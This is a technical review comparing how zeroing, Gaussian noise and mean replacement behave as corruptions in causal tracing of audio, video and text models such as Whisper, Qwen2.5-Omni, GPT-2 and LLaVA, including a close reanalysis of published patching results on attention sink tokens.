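Speech recognisers often don't respond to silence as they do to a missing soundtrack, so silence can be a poor stand-in for one. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files without speech and got text for 40.3% of them. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching", probably because Whisper learned from video transcripts.

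Silence and synthetic noise made up only 3% of those files, so the 40.3% comes mostly from everyday sounds. But the researchers also added silence to 80 speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. In 17.1% of the resulting files, they detected looping text or a phrase from their list of those Whisper often invents, compared with 21.1% when they added everyday sounds instead. They also cut or extended 200 non-speech recordings to set lengths. Whisper produced text for 11.6% of them at 10 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds.

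A lack of non-speech training data does not fully explain why Whisper produces text for audio without speech. Radford and colleagues included segments without speech in the training data and trained the model to output a no-speech marker for them. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that, even with the filter based on that marker on, large-v3 produced text for 44.25% of clips from a collection of environmental sounds and 76.08% from a collection of urban sounds.

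Qwen2.5-Omni took over Whisper's encoder but not its decoder, the part that writes the text, so this evidence transfers only as far as the encoder is involved. The decoder does play a role. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala removed four directions from its hidden states at one layer, the 44.25% fell to 1.50%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear classifier could detect hallucination from the encoder's activations, increasingly well in deeper layers. Shifting those activations cut large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33%, so the encoder's output for such audio also affects whether text appears.

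*MECAT* (2025), a benchmark for describing sounds, provides a few direct observations of audio-language models. Two of its segments contain no discernible speech. When asked to caption the speech in them, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni reported someone saying "I'm going to go ahead and do that" in one and "you" in the other. Two other models reported "Thank you", Whisper's most common hallucination. A later Qwen model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, correctly reported no speech in either segment. Two segments are too few to generalise from, and the request implied that there was speech to describe. But a question about a clip's soundtrack implies that there is a soundtrack in much the same way when it is asked in a corrupted run.

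Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, offer better evidence because they gave models written questions that need no audio. They compared answers without audio to answers with five seconds of silence, Gaussian noise at −40 decibels relative to full scale, or real sounds. On school arithmetic problems, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni scored 79.15% both without audio and with silence, even though silence changed 10.2% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Noise changed 9.6% in the same way. Longer silence and louder noise had larger effects across the models tested, which also included DeSTA2.5 and Voxtral.

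Some of this may be fragility, since any small change to the input can alter a multi-step calculation. The comparison is also with an input that has no audio tokens, whereas a corrupted run in causal tracing usually keeps the tokens and changes their content. Li and colleagues' comparison of one kind of audio with another is closer to causal tracing. Switching from silence to noise changed the correctness of 5.7% of the arithmetic answers, and switching from silence to real sounds changed 8.6%. The effects of silence and noise are therefore closer to each other than either is to no effect, and a researcher who uses one of them should describe it as an input in its own right.

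| Method | Place applied | What remains | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Waveform | The model's response to silence; the clip's length | Duration; whether all or part of the clip is silent |
| Zeroing | Normalised spectrogram | The response to a steady, mid-level hiss | The normalisation formula |
| Zeroing | Pixels before normalisation | The response to black frames | Which frames or regions |
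| Zeroing | Pixels after normalisation | The response to frames of average colour or grey | The processor's constants |
| Zeroing | Encoder output | Identical tokens made from the projector's biases, if it has any | Whether the zeros come before or after the projector |
| Zeroing | Projected tokens | Positions that still take a share of attention | Whether the tokens stay in the sequence |
| Adding noise | Waveform or pixels | The original, partly masked; signs of a noisy recording | σ and the ratio for each clip; any clipping of values; number of draws |
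| Adding noise | Encoder output or projected tokens | The original vectors plus a random offset | σ relative to the embeddings' spread; number of draws |
| Replacing with noise | Waveform or pixels | The response to noise; the clip's length | Type and level of noise; number of draws |
| Mean replacement | Encoder output or projected tokens | Whatever the averaged data have in common | Data, tokens and positions averaged; before or after the projector |

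## Do the three methods give the same indirect effects on the same model?

Zeroing and Gaussian noise gave nearly the same indirect effects in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, but mean-embedding replacement gave smaller effects in clips where the sound determines the answer and larger effects in clips where the picture does. Where the sound determines the answer, it also changed which group of tokens had the strongest effect. Jung and colleagues ran all three methods and wrote that both alternatives to zeroing "align with our findings". The noise results do, but the mean-replacement results agree with one of their two main findings and with the other only in clips where the picture determines the answer.

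### The clips and the tokens they patched

Jung and colleagues (ICML 2026) studied which tokens of one modality hold information from the other. Their clips came from the test set of VGGSound, a collection of everyday videos with class labels. They chose 20 classes, mostly human noises, for the audio-dominant condition and another 20, mostly sports, for the video-dominant condition. Each condition started with 1,000 clips, and the model chose among 20 descriptions for each clip.

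A clip passed the filter if the model's answer to sound and picture together matched its answer to the dominant modality alone and differed from its answer to the other modality alone. The filter doesn't use the label, so a clip can pass even if the model gets it wrong. It runs separately for each model, so averages for different models come from different sets of clips. It kept 349 audio-dominant and 548 video-dominant clips for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, 184 audio-dominant clips for video-SALMONN-o1, and 369 audio-dominant clips for the 7-billion-parameter video-SALMONN2+.

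Jung and colleagues then corrupted the dominant modality, patched the other modality's tokens at every layer, and compared two hypotheses about where the information transferred between modalities is stored.

It may sit in object tokens, as Neo and colleagues' work on LLaVA would suggest. Jung and colleagues looked for these tokens using an image segmentation model for the picture and a sound event detector for the soundtrack.

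The other idea is that it sits in sink tokens. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, describe sinks as tokens that absorb a disproportionate share of attention regardless of their semantic content. Research on image models had suggested that such tokens collect information about the whole picture, even though they tend to lie in the background. Jung and colleagues identified them in three steps:

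1. Find the dimensions in which the marker that opens a text has extremely large activations in the underlying language model. For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B these are dimensions 458 and 2570.
2. At each layer, normalise every token's hidden state and take the larger of its absolute values in those two dimensions. If it is at least 25, the token is a sink at that layer.
3. Count the layers at which each token is a sink. Keep the tokens with the highest counts, up to 1/N of the sequence length.

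They added the third step because the set of sinks varied a lot from layer to layer and grew sharply in the deeper layers. This step makes "sink" a broad label. With N = 2, it covers 603 of the 1,440 video tokens in the audio-dominant clips (42%) and 144 of the 249 audio tokens in the video-dominant clips (58%).

Suharitdamrong and colleagues describe a much sparser pattern in the 3-billion-parameter model. The late jump in attention to video, which that model didn't need for its answers, came from a small number of sinks, generally the first token of a frame. This doesn't contradict Jung and colleagues, who patched all layers, not just the late ones.

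To separate unimodal from cross-modal sinks, Jung and colleagues computed a modality dominance score for each sink at each layer:

MDS = (A(video) − A(audio)) / (A(video) + A(audio))

A(video) is the mean attention the sink receives from video tokens, and A(audio) is the mean from audio tokens. The score is +1 if all of this attention comes from video and −1 if it all comes from audio. They then divided the sinks into two equal halves, so "cross-modal" is a relative term. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the median score of video sinks was 0.45, which means 2.6 times as much attention from the average video token as from the average audio token. A video sink with a score of 0.4 could therefore be in the cross-modal half while still drawing most of its attention from video.

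### What they found with zeroing

When Jung and colleagues zeroed the audio and restored 603 video sinks, the clean answer gained 6.24 points, compared with 5.04 for 613 object tokens and 4.24 for 603 random video tokens. Restoring sinks also had a larger effect than restoring object tokens or equally large random sets in the audio-dominant clips of the other four models. They concluded that sinks hold most of the information passed between modalities. They also found that this information is mainly in the cross-modal half of the sinks, since restoring the 301 cross-modal sinks gave 5.58 points and restoring the 301 unimodal ones gave only 0.65.

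A random 42% of the video tokens recovered 44% of what all video tokens recovered, so a random set's recovery is roughly proportional to its size. The cross-modal sinks are 21% of the tokens but recovered 58%. The unimodal sinks, also 21%, recovered only 7%, so they appear to hold less information about the sound than ordinary video tokens do.

The difference is much smaller in video-dominant clips, where cross-modal sinks made up 29% of the audio tokens and recovered 37% of the all-token effect, compared with 24% for unimodal sinks.

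The tokens' position in the clip may explain part of the pattern in audio-dominant clips. The video tokens of the first two-second chunk, about a fifth of a ten-second clip, can't hold any information about the sound, so patching them has no effect. A set with many tokens from that chunk would score low for that reason alone. Jung and colleagues don't report how the tokens in their sets are spread across the clip.

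They also checked their choice of sets by patching single tokens in 100 clips and ranking them by effect. In audio-dominant clips, 71% to 77% of the most influential tokens were sinks (with N = 2) or object tokens, depending on whether they counted the top 5%, 10% or 20%. However, the two sets would together cover about 67% of the video tokens if they overlapped only by chance. For video-dominant clips, the figures were 84% to 90%, compared with about 83% expected by chance. This check therefore offers only modest support for focusing on these sets.

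An experiment without a corrupted run gives some better evidence for the role of cross-modal sinks. Jung and colleagues built a decoding method that raises attention to cross-modal sinks and lowers attention to unimodal ones while the model writes a caption. On a set of animal clips, the method reduced the proportion of captions that mentioned an absent object from 48.2% to 36.9%. Reversing the intervention didn't increase that proportion (it was 46.8%), but the proportion of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 37.1% to 41.7%.

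### The same patches under three corruptions

Jung and colleagues repeated the patching on Qwen2.5-Omni 7B with Gaussian noise on the raw input and with mean replacement at the encoder's output. The tables give all effects in percentage points, with the token counts reported for zeroing.

Audio-dominant clips (restoring video tokens):

| Tokens restored | Number | IE-clean, zeroing | IE-clean, noise | IE-clean, mean | IE-corrupt, zeroing | IE-corrupt, noise | IE-corrupt, mean |
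|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,440 | 9.61 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 5.28 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Object | 613 | 5.04 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.44 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Sinks, N = 2 | 603 | 6.24 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.94 | 2.9 | −0.2 |
| Random, N = 2 | 603 | 4.24 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.37 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| Sinks, N = 3 | 362 | 4.31 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.94 | 2.0 | −0.9 |
| Random, N = 3 | 362 | 2.97 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.55 | 1.8 | −1.5 |
| Cross-modal, N = 2 | 301 | 5.58 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 2.95 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
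| Unimodal, N = 2 | 301 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| Cross-modal, N = 3 | 181 | 3.54 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.52 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Unimodal, N = 3 | 181 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.4 | −2.5 |

Video-dominant clips (restoring audio tokens):

| Tokens restored | Number | IE-clean, zeroing | IE-clean, noise | IE-clean, mean | IE-corrupt, zeroing | IE-corrupt, noise | IE-corrupt, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
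| All | 249 | 8.21 | 8.4 | 12.8 | 13.63 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Object | 149 | 4.97 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 8.44 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Sinks, N = 2 | 144 | 5.47 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 8.54 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Random, N = 2 | 144 | 4.56 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 6.83 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Sinks, N = 3 | 86 | 4.40 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 7.12 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Random, N = 3 | 86 | 2.70 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.62 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Cross-modal, N = 2 | 72 | 3.03 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 4.53 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
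| Unimodal, N = 2 | 72 | 1.93 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 3.54 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Cross-modal, N = 3 | 43 | 2.15 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.70 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Unimodal, N = 3 | 43 | 1.72 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.19 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

With all video tokens restored in the audio-dominant clips, IE-clean is 9.6 under both zeroing and noise and 6.7 under mean replacement. With all audio tokens restored in the video-dominant clips, it is 8.2 under zeroing, 8.4 under noise and 12.8 under mean replacement. A researcher who used only zeroing would conclude that slightly more information passes from sound into video tokens than from picture into audio tokens. Using only mean replacement would reverse that conclusion, with nearly twice as much information passing from picture into audio tokens as from sound into video tokens.

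Dividing each set's IE-clean by the all-token IE-clean cancels any factor that multiplies all effects equally. The resulting percentages are relative to the all-token IE-clean rather than the total effect, so they are not recovery rates.

| Tokens restored | Audio-dominant: share of tokens | Zeroing | Noise | Mean | Video-dominant: share of tokens | Zeroing | Noise | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
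| Object | 43 | 52 | 53 | 61 | 60 | 61 | 64 | 56 |
| Sinks, N = 2 | 42 | 65 | 65 | 54 | 58 | 67 | 69 | 68 |
| Random, N = 2 | 42 | 44 | 47 | 49 | 58 | 56 | 54 | 61 |
| Sinks, N = 3 | 25 | 45 | 45 | 39 | 35 | 54 | 56 | 56 |
| Random, N = 3 | 25 | 31 | 28 | 28 | 35 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Cross-modal, N = 2 | 21 | 58 | 58 | 48 | 29 | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| Unimodal, N = 2 | 21 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 29 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
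| Cross-modal, N = 3 | 13 | 37 | 38 | 30 | 17 | 26 | 29 | 32 |
| Unimodal, N = 3 | 13 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 17 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

Cross-modal sinks had larger effects than unimodal sinks in all 24 comparisons that the tables allow, across both conditions, both values of N, both measures and all three corruptions. Under mean replacement, they also had larger effects than the somewhat larger random sets. In audio-dominant clips, 301 cross-modal sinks had an effect of 3.2 points, compared with 1.9 for 362 random tokens. The size of the advantage depends on the corruption. In audio-dominant clips with N = 2, the cross-modal half had 8.6 times the effect of the unimodal half under zeroing and 5.3 times under mean replacement.

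The finding that sinks matter more than objects holds less consistently across the three methods. Sinks have larger effects than objects under zeroing and noise in both conditions, and under mean replacement in video-dominant clips. But in audio-dominant clips under mean replacement, 613 object tokens gave 4.1 points and 603 sinks gave 3.6. IE-corrupt gives the same order (0.5 for objects and −0.2 for sinks). The sinks' lead over random tokens also shrank, from 2.0 points under zeroing to 0.3 under mean replacement.

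Under mean replacement, the rank of object tokens among the three sets of similar size depended on the condition. They came first in one condition but last in video-dominant clips, where 149 object tokens gave 7.2 points and 144 random tokens gave 7.8. The random tokens also scored higher on IE-corrupt in these clips.

### Near-duplicate results in the appendix

Jung and colleagues repeated the zeroing experiment with patches after attention to check that their findings didn't depend on where in a layer they patched. The results were almost identical to those of the main experiment. For example, the effects for all video tokens in the audio-dominant clips of Qwen2.5-Omni 7B were 9.61 and 5.29, compared with 9.61 and 5.28 in the main experiment. This seems odd given their test of patching locations, in which restoring the audio tokens worked far better before attention than after it.

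If "after attention" means restoring the output of attention before the model adds it to the hidden state, the likely explanation is that, in an audio-dominant clip, patching a video token's attention outputs at all layers is equivalent to patching its states before attention. The token starts from the same vector in both runs because the frames are the same. Restoring its attention output in the first layer therefore makes its state clean once that output is added. The MLP's output depends only on that state, so the token enters the second layer exactly as it did in the clean run. The same happens in every later layer.

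An audio token's corrupted starting vector remains part of its hidden state at every layer, even if the researcher restores every attention output, so recovery can be very small. Jung and colleagues' explanation is that the patch comes too late for the text tokens to read it in the same layer. That wouldn't be enough by itself, because the text tokens could read a fully restored state one layer later.

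If this is right, the near-duplicate is correct but adds no evidence of robustness, since the two experiments had to agree. But the random tokens, with N = 2, gave 4.24 points in the main experiment and 4.01 in the repeat for audio-dominant clips, and 4.56 and 4.15 for video-dominant ones. Drawing new random tokens can apparently move the average by 0.2 to 0.4 points, about as much as the 0.3-point advantage of sinks over random tokens under mean replacement in audio-dominant clips.

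In the table for audio-dominant clips, all 16 noise values outside the random sets equal the values from the after-attention repeat with zeroing, rounded to one decimal. In video-dominant clips, noise and zeroing differ by up to 0.4 points. Noise may affect Qwen2.5-Omni almost exactly as zeroed audio does, but 16 identical averages would be surprising even then. It's also possible that figures from a zeroing run ended up in the noise column.

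The results for patching after the MLP suggest that such slips can happen. The object tokens in audio-dominant clips have the same values there as in the after-attention table, 5.05 and 2.44. The first is higher than the 4.68 for all video tokens together, and the second is just under their 2.65. The video-dominant clips are therefore better evidence that noise and zeroing agree. In those clips, the sets have the same order by IE-clean under both methods, except that one random set and one set of sinks swap places.

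### What a negative IE-corrupt means here

Under mean replacement, eight of the ten audio-dominant sets have a negative IE-corrupt, which means that restoring them made the corrupted run's answer more likely. Since IE-clean stayed positive, the clean answer also became more likely, so the remaining options must have become less likely. For the 301 unimodal sinks, the clean answer gained 0.6 points and the corrupted answer gained 2.2, so the other options lost 2.8 in total, assuming the two answers always differed.

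These values are also unexpected because a patch that merely disturbed the computation would tend to make the corrupted answer less likely, not more, since that answer is already the most likely option in the corrupted run.

Perhaps mean replacement left some answers unchanged, so that a gain for the clean answer counted against IE-corrupt. That could explain the −0.2 for the 603 sinks, but not all of the −2.2 for the unimodal sinks. To produce −2.2 on their own, the unchanged clips would have to contribute at least 2.2 points to the average IE-clean, which is only 0.6. The patch would then have made the right answer less likely in the remaining clips, where it was supposed to restore it.

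Another hypothesis is that mean replacement damages the visual information in the video tokens, because in the corrupted run they attend to average vectors instead of the soundtrack. Restoring the video tokens would then bring back information about the sound and also repair the visual information. In audio-dominant clips the picture favours a wrong answer, so this repair could strengthen that answer.

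Neither hypothesis easily explains the size of the shift. IE-corrupt was lower under mean replacement than under zeroing by 2.9 points for 181 unimodal sinks and by 2.8 points for all 1,440 video tokens. Across the ten sets, the difference ranged from 1.9 to 3.5 points and didn't grow with the number of tokens. But patching no tokens must give an effect of zero. So either restoring a few tokens is enough to produce the full shift, or the restored and corrupted runs differed in something besides the patch. Jung and colleagues don't report the control that would have exposed such a difference, which is to copy the corrupted run's own states back into it and check that the effect is exactly zero.

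In the video-dominant clips, all the values are positive. Restoring all audio tokens lowered the corrupted answer's probability by about as much under mean replacement as under zeroing. But under mean replacement nearly all of that probability went to the clean answer, while under zeroing 5.4 points went to other options.

### Why might object tokens have overtaken sinks?

The simplest hypothesis is that averaging probabilities reversed the order, which could happen without any difference in what the tokens hold. As in the earlier two-clip example, the order can reverse if the clips left close to even odds by mean replacement are different from those left close to even odds by zeroing. Jung and colleagues report only probabilities, so their data can't rule this out.

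A second possibility is that how much a restored sink helps depends on the tokens around it. Many tokens attend to a sink, and they receive its clean state along with whatever the corrupted tokens contain. A row of identical average vectors may interfere with that clean state more than encoded silence does. Restored object tokens might be less affected if text tokens take information from them more directly. Nobody has tested this in Qwen2.5-Omni.

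The indirect effects could also change if one modality compensates for the other. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Omni 7B captioned clips with black frames in place of the video. For words naming the source of a sound, the contribution from video positions fell by 5.48 logits and the contribution from audio positions rose by 2.13. When silence replaced the sound, the audio contribution fell by 0.67 and the video contribution rose by only 0.13.

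In video-dominant clips the patched tokens are audio tokens, which this model apparently relies on more when the picture is removed. If mean replacement increases this reliance more than black frames do, patching the audio tokens would have a larger effect, consistent with the rise in IE-clean from 8.2 to 12.8. This is also a hypothesis, because the captioning experiments didn't include mean replacement.

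### Method and place changed together

The zeroed and noisy inputs still passed through the encoder, whereas mean replacement overwrote the encoder's output. The 2.9-point drop in audio-dominant clips, even if well measured, could therefore come from the average vector, from bypassing the encoder, or from both. Separating these explanations would require at least some of the missing combinations, which are zeros or noise applied after the encoder and an average applied to the raw input.

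The size of the effects is also hard to interpret without total effects. Under zeroing, the recovery rate for all video tokens was probably about 15%. Mean replacement would give the same rate if its total effect were 44 points. The drop from 9.6 to 6.7 would then reflect weaker damage, which could happen if the average still contained traces of the original clip. But weaker damage wouldn't explain why sinks and objects change order, because dividing both by the same total effect doesn't change their order.

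*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which traces four families of image-and-text models, supplies the details missing here. It adds noise of three standard deviations to all visual tokens at the first layer, enough to reduce accuracy to chance. It measures effects as logit differences and normalises them across samples by the total effect. A reader can therefore at least tell how much damage a patch had to repair, whereas neither the scale of Jung and colleagues' noise nor the damage it caused is known.

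They also give no confidence intervals, which matters most for the reversal. Suppose the difference between the effects of object tokens and sinks has a standard deviation of 10 points across clips. With 349 clips, the standard error of the average difference is 10/√349, or 0.54 points. The objects' lead of 0.5 points under mean replacement would then be compatible with no difference, while the sinks' lead of 1.2 points under zeroing would be a little over two standard errors. In that case, mean replacement would fail to confirm the advantage of sinks in audio-dominant clips, but it would not establish an advantage for objects. The three corruptions presumably used the same clips, so a paired analysis of the change in each clip would be more precise, but it needs results for individual clips.

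Jung and colleagues made this comparison only on Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, which isn't the model where sinks had their clearest lead. In video-SALMONN-o1 under zeroing, sinks beat objects by 9.1 points in the audio-dominant clips, so a shift as large as the one in Qwen2.5-Omni would still leave sinks ahead.

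## Does Gaussian noise remove information or disrupt the model?

Gaussian noise can both remove information and disrupt the model. In GPT-2 small, noise on a name in the prompt hid which name it was, and some later attention heads still didn't work normally after researchers put that information back. This is the most direct evidence of disruption, but it comes from one task in one text model. In models that take images, noise has produced clear traces in one study and none in another, for reasons that may have little to do with disruption.

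### Noise on the subject of a sentence

The noise that Meng and colleagues added to the subject's words had three times the standard deviation of the text embeddings. With ten noise draws for each prompt, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%.

Noise of this size moves the subject's vectors about twice as far as replacing the subject with random words would. If σ is the standard deviation of the embeddings in each dimension, two random words typically differ by √2σ, or about 1.4σ, in each dimension, while the noise typically changes each dimension by 3σ. The resulting vectors are very unlikely to match any real word.

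When Meng and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise from 3σ to σ, the total effects became too small to trace. Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ, which has a standard deviation of about 1.7σ, gave smaller effects than the main experiment, but they were still large enough to trace.

They also drew noise from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, and again the effects were smaller but traceable. This is a little surprising, because such noise has about the same overall variance as the σ noise that had almost no effect. But it also shifts the vectors by the mean embedding, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that this noise is concentrated in the directions in which real words differ, so it hides a word's identity more efficiently.

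In another check, they corrupted both the subject and the token after it. The effects shrank somewhat but still peaked at the subject's last token, so the peak doesn't depend on that token being the last corrupted one. Given these checks, the result probably doesn't depend on the exact shape of the noise. But every variant used random vectors, so the checks don't show whether a realistic replacement for the subject would give the same trace.

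### Noise compared with another word

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to a prompt's subject with replacing it with another prompt's subject. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts matched in length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They corrupted the subject each way in GPT-2 XL and restored five adjacent MLPs at the subject's last token. The estimated effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

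Zhang and Nanda saw this difference both in probability and in the logit recovery rate. Some of the difference in recovery rate may come from dividing by different total effects. On these prompts, the clean answer led the other prompt's answer by 6.85 logits on average. They used each pair in both directions, so replacement turns this average lead into an equal deficit, a total effect of 13.7 logits. If noise leaves "Paris" and "Rome" with equal logits, the total effect is only 6.85. A patch that adds one logit then scores 0.15 under noise and 0.07 under replacement.

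This can't be the whole explanation, because noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda also traced simple arithmetic in GPT-J (6 billion parameters). For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched. Zhang and Nanda state that they are not claiming results from noise are illusory or inflated.

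A higher peak is therefore weak evidence that noise disrupts a model. Better evidence comes from the sentence about John and Mary, in which "John" appears twice and GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Earlier research had worked out much of how the model does this:

- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads steer later heads away from the repeated name.
- Name-mover heads attend from the last position to the remaining name and copy it into the answer.

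Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored one head at a time. When they used probability as the measure, replacing the name detected one of the three name-mover heads, three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two duplicate-token heads. Noise detected no name-mover heads, two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate-token head. Each corruption therefore gave a different, incomplete list of the heads involved.

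Under noise, one duplicate-token head in the first layer also appeared to harm the answer, although earlier research had found that it helps. In clean runs, this head attends from the second "John" to the first, but Zhang and Nanda found that this attention largely disappeared under noise. They suspect that noise affects the early layers most, since this head receives the noisy vector directly.

They then measured the name-mover heads' attention from the last position. In clean runs, these heads' attention to "Mary" averages 0.58. Replacement preserves this pattern but swaps the roles of the two names. Under noise, attention splits between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21).

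Zhang and Nanda interpret the split as a sign that noise disrupts the heads. But the split would also be reasonable if the model lacked the information about who gave the book, since it would then have no basis for favoring one name over the other. Repeating the measurement on a prompt in which a third person gives the book would help to distinguish these explanations.

The restoration experiment is harder to explain by missing information alone. The S-inhibition heads largely determine where the name movers attend, so restoring their output should steer the name movers' attention away from "John" again. Restoring it recovered the whole logit difference after replacement (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), even though replacement left the unrestored states favouring "John" and noise left no such competing answer. The name movers' attention also nearly returned to normal after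 replacement, but not after noise.

The difference is probably larger than these two scores suggest. Suppose the clean logit difference is *L*, replacement reverses it to −*L*, and noise reduces it to nearly zero. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then adds about 2.1*L* after replacement but only 0.5*L* after noise. Zhang and Nanda speculate, on evidence they call tentative, that other corrupted information still reaches the name movers under noise and keeps the restored signal from working.

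The disagreement also depended on which words they corrupted. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead and left the second "John" intact, noise and replacement detected exactly the same heads, measured by logit difference, including all three name movers. In this task, changing the corrupted words affected the result at least as much as changing the corruption method.

### Noisy pictures

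A picture has no single token that corresponds to a name, so researchers usually corrupt the whole picture. BLIP, an early image-and-text model, represents a picture as 577 vectors. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) multiplied these vectors by noise rather than adding it, drawing the noise from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and an adjustable standard deviation ν. They then restored states while BLIP answered questions about the colours of objects.

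To choose ν, they tried values from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs for each, and averaged the recovery rate over all layers and tokens. Recovery generally fell as the noise increased, but it was negative at a few noise levels and barely changed at the highest ones. They chose 5 to avoid noise so weak that patching is trivial or so strong that nothing can restore the answer. They also asked why more noise doesn't steadily reduce performance, but left the question open.

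Multiplying values by random noise may explain part of this. At ν = 5, the multiplier is negative 42% of the time, so the noise often reverses a value's sign as well as changing its size. At much higher levels, the multiplier's mean of 1 hardly matters, and tripling ν mostly makes the same random pattern three times as large, which has little further effect if later layers rescale their inputs. Negative recovery rates can also come from pictures on which noise barely changes the right answer's probability, or raises it.

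Palit and colleagues found that only the last layer of BLIP's question encoder and the last three layers of its answer decoder had much effect. They consider whether the model hardly uses the picture before these layers, but the noise could also explain the encoder result. BLIP gives its text tokens access to the picture at every layer, so a state restored in the middle of the encoder is exposed to the noisy picture again in every later layer, while a state restored in the last layer goes straight to the decoder. This would favour the last layer even if the middle layers were important in the clean run. Palit and colleagues similarly note that the final layers may override earlier ones that still have a weak effect.

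Gaussian noise gave no usable trace in LLaVA. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) added it to all 576 visual tokens and to the words that refer to the picture, such as "this building". Restoring MLPs or attention layers, even ten layers at a time, didn't recover the answer. They attribute this to the amount of noise, because tracing in text models usually corrupts fewer than five tokens.

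But this failure doesn't show that noise disrupted LLaVA. If the answer depends on information spread over many visual tokens, restoring one position would recover little under any method that destroys the whole picture, because the other positions would stay corrupted. Showing that noise in particular caused the failure would require applying another corruption to the same 576 tokens and finding that the same patches then recover the answer.

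Basu and colleagues instead left the picture intact and changed the question. For a photograph of the Space Needle, the clean question is "Which city is this building located in?". They replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the model no longer needed the picture to answer and the probability of "Seattle" dropped. They then restored states from the clean run. Restoring a single early MLP was often enough to produce a clear effect, and the strongest effects came from the first four layers. In the text model LLaMA, the corresponding effects were in layers 4 to 7 and appeared only when at least five layers were restored at once.

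The new corruption also prevented them from tracing the visual tokens. LLaVA receives the picture before the question, so these tokens have the same states in both runs, and patching them has no effect. The method can identify where the model processes the reference to the building, but not which visual tokens carry the building's identity. Basu and colleagues studied how information passes from the visual tokens separately, by measuring how much those tokens contribute through attention.

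Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, did get clear results with image noise. They added the noise to the picture before it reached the encoder, and traced LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat on 500 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. They asked the models whether each object was in the photograph and recorded the probability of "yes". They divided the tokens into seven groups, including the visual tokens that cover the object, the words that name it and the last token of the prompt. In each restored run, they patched the attention output, the MLP output or the hidden state of one group at one layer.

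Their main result is that restoring the last token's attention output in the middle layers recovers much of the answer. They conclude that the model gathers information about the object from the picture and the question there. Restoring MLP outputs had an effect first at the object's visual tokens, then in the middle layers at the words naming the object, and finally at the last token.

Image noise might have worked for them and not for Basu and colleagues for several reasons. Their noise passed through the encoder, so the resulting tokens were at least its normal output for a noisy photograph. A yes-or-no answer is also easier to restore than the name of a city. Every object they asked about was present, so any patch that makes "yes" more likely counts as recovery, whether or not it carries information about that object. The same test with absent objects would show how much of the effect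 is a general tendency towards "yes". They describe the noise as "controlled" but don't give its strength, so it's unclear how much of the picture survived.

### When noise agrees with other methods

Noise is easy to apply because it keeps the number of tokens the same and doesn't need a second input that differs from the first only in the relevant detail, although researchers have made such pairs for some images. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing a word with a comparable one wherever possible, but they accept noise when no comparable word exists or the two prompts would have different lengths.

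Tracing with noise also often identifies the same main components as other methods. Zhang and Nanda traced a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, using noise and replacement with three measures each. All six combinations detected the same two heads at the last position, which earlier research had identified as moving the answer there. With the logit difference, tracing with noise also flagged more heads elsewhere.

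In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda describe the heads detected by noise and replacement as mostly disjoint. However, two heads appeared with both methods under every measure, and by logit difference each method detected five helpful heads, three of which were the same. Noise missed one head that replacement found under every measure and that earlier research had identified, and it added several that look spurious. In these two tasks, noise was fairly reliable for the strongest components but much less so for weaker ones.

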